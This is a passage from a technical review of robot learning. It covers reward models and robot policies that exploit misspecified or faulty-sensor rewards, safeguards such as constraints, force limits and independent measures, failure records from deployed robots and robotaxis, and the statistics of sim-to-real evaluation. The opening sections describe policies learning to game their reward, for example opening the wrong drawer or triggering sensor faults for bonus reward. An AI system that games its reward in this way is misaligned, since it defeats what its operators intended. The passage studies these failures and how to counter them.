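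Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal how poorly it distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise, but ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. The drawer experiment showed that true success can rise along with exploitation, so an engineer who watches only for a fall in success may miss the exploitation.

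### Rewards from faulty sensors

A reward that describes the right goal can still go wrong if the robot measures it badly. Opryshko and colleagues modelled this with two simulated running robots. One received a false bonus when it moved forward fast and hit the ground hard, which imitated an overloaded inertial sensor. The other received a false bonus when it ran fast with its front end close to the ground, which imitated a failed optical speed sensor. An ordinary learning algorithm learned to exploit both faults at the expense of the intended task.

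The policy learns to cause this error, so a fault that random movement rarely triggers can become frequent. This differs from the sensor errors in earlier sections, which gave the policy incorrect information about the world.

Their remedy examines each new experience before the policy learns from it:

1. If the observed reward is close to what a learned reward model predicts, the experience passes.
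2. Otherwise, the algorithm trains two copies of the policy for a short time, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores both copies using its current estimates of reward and long-term value.
4. It discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score.

Across ten training runs per task, this method achieved about the same true performance as training on the correct reward. But it needs initial data free of the exploit, and most of the tests compared the two copies using the simulator's exact dynamics, while a physical robot has no such model of its surroundings.

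The method also can't infer a penalty that the reward leaves out. Its estimates come from the observed rewards, so if crushing an object never changed the reward, both copies of the policy can crush objects without lowering their scores.

### Constraints and force limits

Once engineers have identified a harm, they can treat it as a constraint instead of another term in the sum:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

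Designers can set a limit $d$ on damage, as measured by $C$, instead of deciding how many successful lifts a broken object is worth. $C$ still has to measure the right thing. A limit of 1% breakage averaged over 100 randomized worlds allows a policy to break every object in one of them, so a separate limit for each world is safer.

A force limit in the robot's own controller works regardless of what the reward left out. In the grip example, a limit of 18 newtons per finger would prevent all breakage. The robot would drop objects when the friction coefficient is below 0.27, and these drops would appear in the success rate. The limit has to apply to the force on the real robot, since simulated contact forces can be wrong by several newtons, as in the finger-tapping test by Cha and colleagues. It also has to suit the object, since a limit that protects a wine glass may be too low for a full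 saucepan. Limiting grip force does not stop the robot's elbow from hitting a lamp.

Contact can be gentler without reducing success. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes tests in which people steered robots through contact-heavy tasks. Controlling force instead of position cut peak contact force by 55–71% and raised success from 80–87% to 100%. Because people made the decisions, the result supports the controller but doesn't show that a learned policy would do as well with it.

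### Human review and independent measures

People can help most before training starts. Luo and colleagues propose collecting one set of rollouts from the initial policy, labelling the outcomes, and comparing the reward model's average score for each type of outcome. On the drawer task, the warning sign is that wrong-drawer failures score above the average of all rollouts. In a cube-stacking task, the policy in effect chose between the right cube and a decoy, so they compared wrong-cube stacks with successful ones. The check was correct in all nine of their simulated studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In the one cube arrangement that it flagged, training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%.

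The check needs 120 to 512 labelled rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a full training run, so a person could do it by watching videos. It covers only the kinds of failure that reviewers have a label for and that the initial policy already produces. A hairline crack or an overheated motor may not be visible on video.

Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures, while correcting the reward worked better. After each rollout, they copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score images of the edited scene. In those images, the upper drawer was no further open than at the start. On the original policy's rollouts, this cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of all rollouts. On the real arm, policies trained this way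 opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate with Robometer's original reward, and succeeded about as often. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful rollouts also nudged the other drawers.

The repair requires a simulator during training. It also prevents the judge from seeing damage to other objects, so a robot that broke a neighbouring glass would still earn full reward unless another reward term penalised the breakage.

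Gumbsch and colleagues instead rewrote the judge's instructions using a few human demonstrations. A second model proposed new wording, and the researchers kept whatever reduced false successes. On a task of placing a can, the judge wrongly reported success in 26.1% of unfinished clips with the original instruction. The best rewrite reduced this to zero, but the judge then missed 31.2% of the real successes. Policies trained with the new instructions still did better on simulated tasks and on a real robot that put a lid on a pot, where the success rate was about 20 percentage points higher after some 100 rollouts. The judge's error rates were measured on the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they are probably too low. The examples of failure were also just the early parts of successful demonstrations, so they showed unfinished tasks but not other failures, such as a cracked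 cup or the wrong object.

A more general safeguard is to evaluate the policy with a measurement not used in its training. For robot hands, Abuelsamen recommends reporting how deeply the fingers sink into the object, calculated by code that neither the reward nor the rule for ending a rollout uses. The proposed threshold of 2 millimetres is only a convention, and applying it strictly could reject realistic grasps. In one data set of recorded human grasps, the average overlap was 3.25 millimetres.

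Such a measurement loses its independence if engineers keep using it to choose between policies. Bora makes this point about curriculum gates, which select for whatever passes them even though they aren't part of the reward. If a team trains 50 policies and keeps the one with the least measured overlap, that policy may be gentle, or it may use a grasp that the measurement misses. A second measurement not used for selection, such as inspecting the real objects for damage, can help show which is true.

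## What records of deployed robots show

Burro makes wheeled robots that tow and carry loads in nurseries, vineyards and industrial yards. *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) is the company's own account of eight years of running them, written by a co-founder. It covers conditions that no simulation had predicted, including sensor interference and greenhouses that changed around the robots. It also covers GPS multipath, in which satellite signals bounce off nearby surfaces and arrive late, so the receiver computes the wrong position. This error depends on where the robot is, so a single calibration can't remove it.

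### Hours and parts without failure counts

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the amount of work done, so a list of surprises isn't enough. Burro (2026) reports more than 750 robots, 240,000 miles and 800,000 hours of autonomy, but gives no count of failures or human interventions.

Even the 800,000 hours are hard to interpret. Eight months earlier, Robotics and Automation News (2025) had reported the same number of hours but only 175,000 miles, rather than 240,000. Floral Daily's *US OH flower farm expands autonomous robot fleet*, in almost the same wording, gives 600,000 hours and 165,000 miles. At a walking pace of 3 miles an hour, the robots would cover 240,000 miles in 80,000 hours, so they were probably standing still for most of the time Burro counts. If they had failed 800 times, they would have failed once per 1,000 counted hours but once per 100 hours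 of driving.

The humanoid maker Figure says in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. Figure's targets were for the robots to load all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets.

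The target for correct loading leaves room for regular mistakes. At three parts per cycle, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, or 240 per ten-hour shift. A robot that loaded exactly 99% of them correctly would make about two mistakes a shift and 300 over the whole deployment. Figure also estimates that the robots took 1.2 million steps, but doesn't say how often they fell. A BMW manager quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* calls the pilot successful, also without giving a failure rate.

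Figure reports that the forearm is the most common point of hardware failure in its robots, because motors, electronics and moving cables share a tight space that is hard to cool. The next model has no moving cables or distribution board in the wrist. Figure doesn't separate failures caused by wear from those caused by heat or poor design. It also built tools for calibrating robots on site so that they would perform alike, but doesn't report how much their calibration had differed.

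Companies can also publish only part of a result. In *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, Neely (2026) retells a trade newsletter's account of two trials in November 2026. Xiaomi reported that two humanoids sorted parts for eight hours without a malfunction, but would not say how many parts they sorted. AGIBOT was more open about six humanoids that worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai shop. Four finished the shift, one couldn't get past a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop, and another couldn't stock shelves.

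Researchers tend to describe failures more precisely. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports on learned, camera-based controllers that inserted cables and soldered motors on a production line, using less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task. Two failures stood out when the researchers ran the first version of each policy. The policy couldn't guide the cable or soldering iron to the hole when a motor was in a configuration missing from the training data, and the network that judges success sometimes didn't recognise a finished job. Neither failure involved drift or wear. The researchers used DAgger to collect corrections from these failures, then retrained the policies. The paper's throughput figure for a full eight-hour shift is a projection.

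*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides the kind of count that the companies leave out. In an experiment with 96 robots, the researchers logged 9,834 episodes and separated failed attempts from system errors. They recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots, or about one incident per 330 episodes. Two robots succeeded in most of their episodes while two others mostly failed, a difference that a fleet average would hide. The counts alone are not enough to determine whether this difference came from the robots' hardware, calibration or surroundings.

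### What human help conceals

Human intervention can make a poor policy look reliable. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched every episode of data collection and took over when the policy failed. With this help, 98% of 1,009 episodes on three real tasks were completed, although the policies' initial success rates were low.

If a policy completes 40% of its jobs on its own and an operator rescues 97% of the failures, together they complete 98.2%. If a worn gripper then halves the policy's own success rate to 20%, they still complete 97.6%, but the operator's workload rises by a third.

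Intervention counts are useful only if everyone counts interventions the same way. For runs that typically last an hour, *Habilis-β* (2026) defines an intervention as any case in which the robot exceeds the time limit for a task cycle or an operator stops it and has to restore it to working order. Under this rule, a robot that scratches every part but finishes on time without being stopped has no interventions, so damage has to be counted separately.

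Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, argues that supervised driving hides problems too. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that humans or simulations may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some rivals are trying to reach full autonomy from driver-assistance systems, but the example above supports it.

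### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Public records of automated driving are unusually good because US manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out:

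1. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way, and moved off to clear the road.

The old feature had not caused this behaviour before, and testing evidently missed how it would interact with the new predictions. The software prioritised clearing the road over staying stopped, an error much like a wrongly weighted term in a reward. The sensors were not at fault. Nobody was hit, so a safety metric that counted only collisions would have recorded no failure.

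It is unclear how far learning was involved. Waymo says it relies on a few large learned models, with a separate AI-based layer that checks planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo doesn't say in its recall report whether engineers wrote the new prediction method and the faulty priority by hand or the system learned them from data.

Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. The company later linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from the seven weeks after 25 September. School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* gives the fleet's distance as about 2 million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate doesn't measure how often the cars fail when they meet a stopped school bus, which is the only situation where they can make this mistake. Waymo's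 report doesn't give the number of such encounters, and 12 failures in 1,000 would be much more alarming than 12 in 100,000.

The number of failures is also uncertain. The first known case led to no citation, so citations undercount failures. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened its investigation because of media reports and judged from the distance Waymo's vehicles had driven that similar incidents had likely happened before.

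The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five incidents in November, after a software update. Waymo gradually rolled out another update to the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so these incidents don't establish whether a car with the later update could still illegally pass a stopped school bus.

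A case in January 2026 had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

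Cars kept passing buses after the December recall, so the outcome supports Koopman's statement in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue. The January case shows that human help can cause failures as well as hide them, but it doesn't show that the original software fault remained. The investigation is still open, and Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

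### Blinded cameras and a flooded road

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving or FSD, is a clearer case of degraded sensing. It relies on cameras, and since 2021 Tesla has used a detector meant to identify poor visibility. NHTSA is investigating whether the detector fails to detect it and warn the driver. The agency has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

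Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* adds that in several of these crashes the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. FSD uses neural networks to interpret its camera images, so learned parts were involved, but the crashes don't isolate their effect from other factors. The camera image was poor, the detector may have missed that, and the driver may have had no warning or too little time to react.

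The count may also be incomplete. NHTSA suspects that Tesla under-reports related crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency was still asking Tesla for data in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

In another Waymo case, the car failed even though its sensors worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi detected water that it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The company left the "cause" field blank, so the report does not show whether a learned component was responsible for the car continuing. The report also omits that the flood swept the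 car away, which The Washington Times (2026) reported.

### Causes assigned afterwards

Investigators often have to decide from incomplete evidence whether a failure came from a sensor fault, a change in contact or a wrong goal. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to wrongly giving priority to other hazards "and/or" not recognising the zone. The first is an error of priorities and the second an error of perception. The software update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, so even a successful repair wouldn't show which error mattered more.

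Robots can do some of this diagnosis themselves. In *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025), a robot predicts the result of each action in simple terms, such as "all the cups are in the box". If the real result differs, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action there. Suppose one cup ended up outside the box. If it also ends up outside in simulation, the robot attributes the mismatch to its prediction model. If all the cups end up inside, the robot attributes the mismatch to the gap between simulation and reality. In the first case, it then generates many similar simulated scenes and retrains the prediction model on them.

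The method assumes that the robot isn't broken and that nobody disturbed the scene, so a failure caused by a worn finger would go into one of the same two categories. Matching results in simulation and reality also don't prove a shared cause, because a cup can fall out of the box in simulation for a different reason. To identify wear, engineers would need to inspect the finger or repeat the action with a new one.

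### Should deployed policies keep learning?

If tests can't cover everything a robot will meet, one response is to let it keep learning after deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for this whenever the policy can't be made optimal in advance and a trustworthy reward signal is still available during use. They give four reasons why conditions change after deployment: the policy's own actions alter its surroundings, hardware and environments change, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training never included. A fixed policy then gets worse until engineers retrain it, and afterwards it starts getting worse again.

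They illustrate wear with a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright while its joint rusts. For a rod of length $l$ and mass $m$, at an angle $\theta$ from upright and turning at speed $\omega$, the angular acceleration is

$$\dot\omega = \frac{3}{ml^2}\left(A + \frac{mgl}{2}\sin\theta\right) - b\,\omega$$

$A$ is the motor torque chosen by the policy, and the other term in brackets is the torque from gravity. The last term is friction, whose coefficient $b$ grows over time. One policy kept learning for 250,000 steps. Behdin and colleagues also saved a copy of it every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. The later copies did as well as the policy that kept learning when there was no rust, but with rust they failed as friction increased, because they had never learned to apply enough torque. The pattern held across 30 runs.

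The experiment shows that a policy trained at low friction can fail at high friction, but not that the policy's weights have to keep changing, because Behdin and colleagues didn't test a fixed policy with online adaptation, such as Rapid Motor Adaptation. They argue that such methods handle only the kinds of change present in training, which is a fair objection when nobody foresaw the fault. The simulated learner also had accurate sensors and an exact reward. On a real robot, the encoder that measures the pendulum's angle may age along with the joint. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor could corrupt the learning signal, and they limit their position to signals that can be trusted.

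Their two examples of commercial success are a code-completion tool and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Both get plentiful feedback, and a single bad decision usually does little harm. For robots, *ARMADA* (2025) offers some support. After two rounds of retraining on data collected during use, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method. ARMADA started with more interventions, so it had more room to improve. Its policy also changed between evaluation rounds, which is closer to periodic retraining than to continuous learning.

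The case for fixed policies is that they are easier to test. A network that learns from new experience can overwrite old skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A robot that handles only dry boxes all summer may get worse at gripping damp ones, and nobody will notice until damp boxes arrive. Test results also apply only to the version that engineers tested. The code-completion tool is updated every 1.5 to 2 hours. At one rollout a minute, a robot needs five hours for 300 test rollouts, so a policy updated that often would change at least twice during the test.

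The school-bus failures support this concern because a change to one component made an old feature dangerous. However, engineers released that update deliberately, and the cars weren't learning on the road. The fix was also an update, and a system that was never updated would have kept making the mistake. Behdin and colleagues similarly argue that fixed policies aren't a safe alternative, because they either degrade or depend on people to step in. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner misbehaves.

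Waymo's practice falls between the two positions. The company collects data from its fleet, retrains its models, and validates the new version in simulation and through its safety process. This gives testers a fixed version to examine, but it also delays updates, and every car can repeat a known mistake in the meantime.

The argument for continual learning is stronger when hardware wears than when goals change. A robot with a stiffened joint still gets the information it needs to adapt from its reward, as long as it can measure whether it completed the task. But if the owner starts to care about scratched parts, further learning won't help until somebody adds a penalty for scratches to the reward.

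## Do simulated scores predict real ones, and how many trials are enough

Testing on a real robot is slow and wears out the machine, so engineers would like to do most of it in simulation. To see whether they can, researchers run paired studies, in which they test the same policies on the same tasks in a simulator and on a robot, then compare the scores. Most of the policies below learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulator is used only to test them.

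### Success rates, correlation and rank order

The strictest comparison is whether success rates match, so that a policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated rollouts also succeeds in 80% of real ones. Many researchers settle for a weaker standard. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests meant only to get the relative performance of policies right, which is enough for a team choosing between two policies.

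Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures ranking mistakes. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and there are $N$ policies, then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

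where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 50% and 52% therefore costs little, while swapping 10% and 90% costs a lot. Spearman's rank correlation, an older measure, uses only the order and treats both swaps alike.

Both $r$ and MMRV can look good when the success rates are badly wrong. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated scenes automatically, reports these results for stacking dishes:

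| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 100% | 34% | −66 points |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% | 64% | −36 points |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | −40 points |

Here $r$ is 0.88 and MMRV is 0, its best possible value, but the simulated success rates are on average 47 percentage points too low. An engineer could use this simulator to reject the third policy, but not to decide whether the first is reliable enough to use.

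A correlation over three policies is also weak evidence. Three pairs of unrelated scores would have a positive correlation this strong about 16% of the time. With six policies, a measured correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.99.

The correlation also depends on which policies are tested. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Including a very bad policy makes a high correlation easier to get, because almost any simulator will rank it last. One of SIMPLER's six test policies came from the very start of its training.

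Calculating one correlation across several tasks can hide mistakes in how a simulator ranks policies. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, because four methods per task are too few for a stable result. Suppose two policies really succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that gives them 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one, ranks them wrongly on both. The correlation over all four pairs is still 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task in simulation, as they do in reality. *H2RBench* also reports task-level MMRV, which would reveal the mistake.

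### Simulators built for testing

To match a simulator to a real robot, SIMPLER uses system identification to fit the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. It then puts a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and matches the objects' colours and textures to the real ones.

On three groups of tasks with a Google robot, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.92, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. When the developers instead ranked policies by how closely they predicted the demonstrators' actions in recordings held back from training, the correlation was 0.31 and the MMRV was 0.375. A policy's imitation error is therefore a poor guide to its success, as the theory of compounding errors suggests.

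SIMPLER can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, because its background is a flat photograph. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions from a few minutes of video. The reconstruction supplies the images, and a conventional physics engine computes the motion. The paper compares several policies in six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy and scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

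By contrast, scores on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with hand-built scenes, couldn't separate the good policies from the bad ones. Nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

Before testing the policies in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each one on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real scores was too low to rank the policies accurately. The simulator therefore scores a slightly modified version of each policy.

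To find out why this step was necessary, the study mixed real and simulated parts within one rollout. Simulated motion with real camera images caused no drop in performance, while real motion with simulated images caused a drop of about 25%, so the images were the main problem. But this test used one policy on three tasks, and all the tasks in the study involved rigid objects, so the result doesn't show that contact errors are harmless in tasks such as inserting a tight peg.

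A good correlation in one study may not carry over to other tasks. *SimFoundry* tested policies in PolaRiS, and most did poorly, particularly on tasks where they had received extra training on real data. Success rates in *SimFoundry*'s own simulations were closer to the real ones, though still far off in the table above.

Another approach replaces the physics engine with a *learned world model*, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action. Jain and colleagues tested the open model Ctrl-World and had people score its videos. When the robot touched an object, the videos often showed made-up events, and the model's MMRV was 0.22. They note that other studies have had promising results in narrower settings. Their test dates from December 2025 and covers a single model, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

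World Labs, a company that promotes simulated testing, says in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that its reconstructed simulations predict the relative performance of policies on hardware and where they will fail. It does not claim that the simulations predict success rates.

### Six of 50 in simulation, 47 of 50 on the robot

*AutoEval* (2025) contains some of the clearest cases of a simulator misjudging a policy. The researchers tested six policies in SIMPLER and on a real WidowX arm, with 50 rollouts for each policy and task. These are some of the results:

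| Policy | Task | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open $\pi_0$ | put eggplant in sink | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Open $\pi_0$ | put eggplant in basket | 45 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| OpenVLA | close drawer | 2 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| SuSIE | close drawer | 41 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| OpenVLA | open drawer | 32 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Averaging the two eggplant tasks would hide the first two errors almost completely. Across both tasks, Open $\pi_0$ succeeded in 51 of 100 simulated rollouts and 54 of 100 real ones.

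The drawer results show how much a simulator's accuracy can depend on the task. With the same drawer, simulator and six policies, the correlation between simulated and real success is 0.94 for opening the drawer and 0.27 for closing it. For closing, MMRV is 0.46, which means the simulator typically misranks a policy relative to another whose real success rate is very different.

The researchers suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, but they didn't isolate a cause. No single correction factor would fix these scores, because some are far too low and others far too high.

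### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Real trials can correct a simulator's average error even if nobody knows its cause. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*:

1. Draw many test conditions at random, such as objects and starting positions, and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
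2. Choose a few of these conditions at random and run the policy on them on the real robot too.
3. Average the difference between the real and simulated scores over this paired set.
4. Add that average difference to the average simulated score.

With $n$ paired conditions and $N$ further simulated ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

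where $f_i$ is the simulated score and $Y_i$ the real one. Suppose a policy averages 70% over 1,000 simulated conditions. On the 60 paired conditions, it averages 68% in simulation and 55% in reality. The correction is −13 points, so the estimate is 57%.

This estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, but it is more precise than real trials alone only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same spread, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. This correlation is measured across different conditions for *one* policy, so a simulator that ranks policies well can still fail to predict which objects a particular policy will drop.

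Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. With 60 paired objects and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real scores, the method needed just over 25% fewer real trials to reach an equally narrow interval. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. For the same policy with a different set of starting positions, the correlation was close to zero and the method saved no trials.

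More simulation can't shrink the interval indefinitely, because the correction still depends on the few real trials. The statistical guarantee assumes that the additional simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. In the experiment, the additional objects came from an existing library of 3D models, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real set, so the assumption holds only approximately.

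### How much 20 trials can show

Suppose one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 real rollouts (60%) and another in 16 of 20 (80%). If both policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about 17% of such comparisons ($p \approx 0.17$ in a standard test of two proportions).

The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. It contains every rate $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p$ lies within $z$ standard errors:

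$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. Twelve successes in 20 trials then give an interval from 39% to 78%, and 16 successes give one from 58% to 92%. A simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error with $\hat p$ in place of $p$. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

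Rare failures need many more trials. If a policy fails with probability $q$, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, roughly $3/n$:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
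| 300 | 1.0% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |

Twenty trials without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 13.9%. At the pace of Figure's robots at BMW, about 240 cycles a shift, that rate would mean 33 failures a shift.

Published experiments often use even fewer trials. Abuelsamen found that 89 of 113 papers on learned hand control report tests on a real robot, and 19 of those don't state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 papers that give a number of trials for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with any true success rate from 49% to 94%.

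Abuelsamen calculates that measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points takes 93 trials in the worst case, and measuring it to within 5 takes 381. If one policy succeeds 50% of the time and another 70%, about 93 trials of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Pairing can lower that number. The experimenter runs both policies from the same starting conditions and looks only at the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. If the policies disagree in 30% of cases, Abuelsamen calculates that the comparison needs 57 pairs, or 114 rollouts instead of 186. With a true difference of 20 points, the better policy would win about 14 of the 17 disagreements. Two equally good policies would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The 30% disagreement rate is an assumption, and at a rate of 50% pairing would not reduce the number of rollouts.

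### Stopping a test early

Running 20 trials and then adding more if the result isn't yet convincing invalidates the usual significance calculation. If an experimenter compares two equally good policies at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the chance of a false discovery rises from 5% to about 14%.

*Sequential tests* remain valid when researchers check the results repeatedly during an experiment. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for tasks that either succeed or fail. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to partial scores.

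Their test works like a series of bets on the new policy. It starts with a stake of $X = 1$. After each pair of trials, with scores between 0 and 1 for the new and the old policy, the stake becomes

$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

where $\xi$, the share of the stake at risk, may depend only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, however cleverly the experimenter bets. The probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can check after every pair, stop once the stake reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false discovery.

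With $\xi = 0.5$ and scores of 0 or 1, each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, each loss halves it, and a draw leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are enough to stop, because $1.5^8$ is about 26.

Partial scores speed this up because they can separate two policies in trials that would otherwise be draws. If one policy completes 90% of a task and the other never moves, both have failed, but their partial scores differ by 0.9. In tests on more than 4,500 recorded hardware rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that score only success or failure. Abuelsamen cites one comparison from the paper that took 18 trials with partial scores and 80 with only success or failure.

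Partial scores also measure average progress instead of how often a policy succeeds. A policy that always completes 90% of the task but never finishes averages 0.9. One that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.7. This test would rank the first policy higher, although it never succeeds.

### Sharing the cost of real trials

If a convincing comparison takes hundreds of rollouts, researchers can automate them. *AutoEval* uses a trained network to judge success from camera images and a second policy to put the objects back after each trial. One arm completed about 850 rollouts in 24 hours with three human interventions. AutoEval's scores closely matched those from human-run tests, with a correlation of 0.94 and an MMRV of 0.015. The team has opened two of its test stations to other researchers, who can submit policies over the internet.

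RoboArena spreads evaluation across laboratories that own the same kind of robot set-up. According to Abuelsamen, it has run hundreds of double-blind comparisons between pairs of policies at seven institutions. Simulated scores from PolaRiS correlate with RoboArena's at 0.98, although Jain and colleagues note that the PolaRiS tasks cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests and leave out soft objects and complex contact. Abuelsamen also notes that RoboArena's results come without confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy, so it is hard to tell whether policies ranked next to each other really differ.

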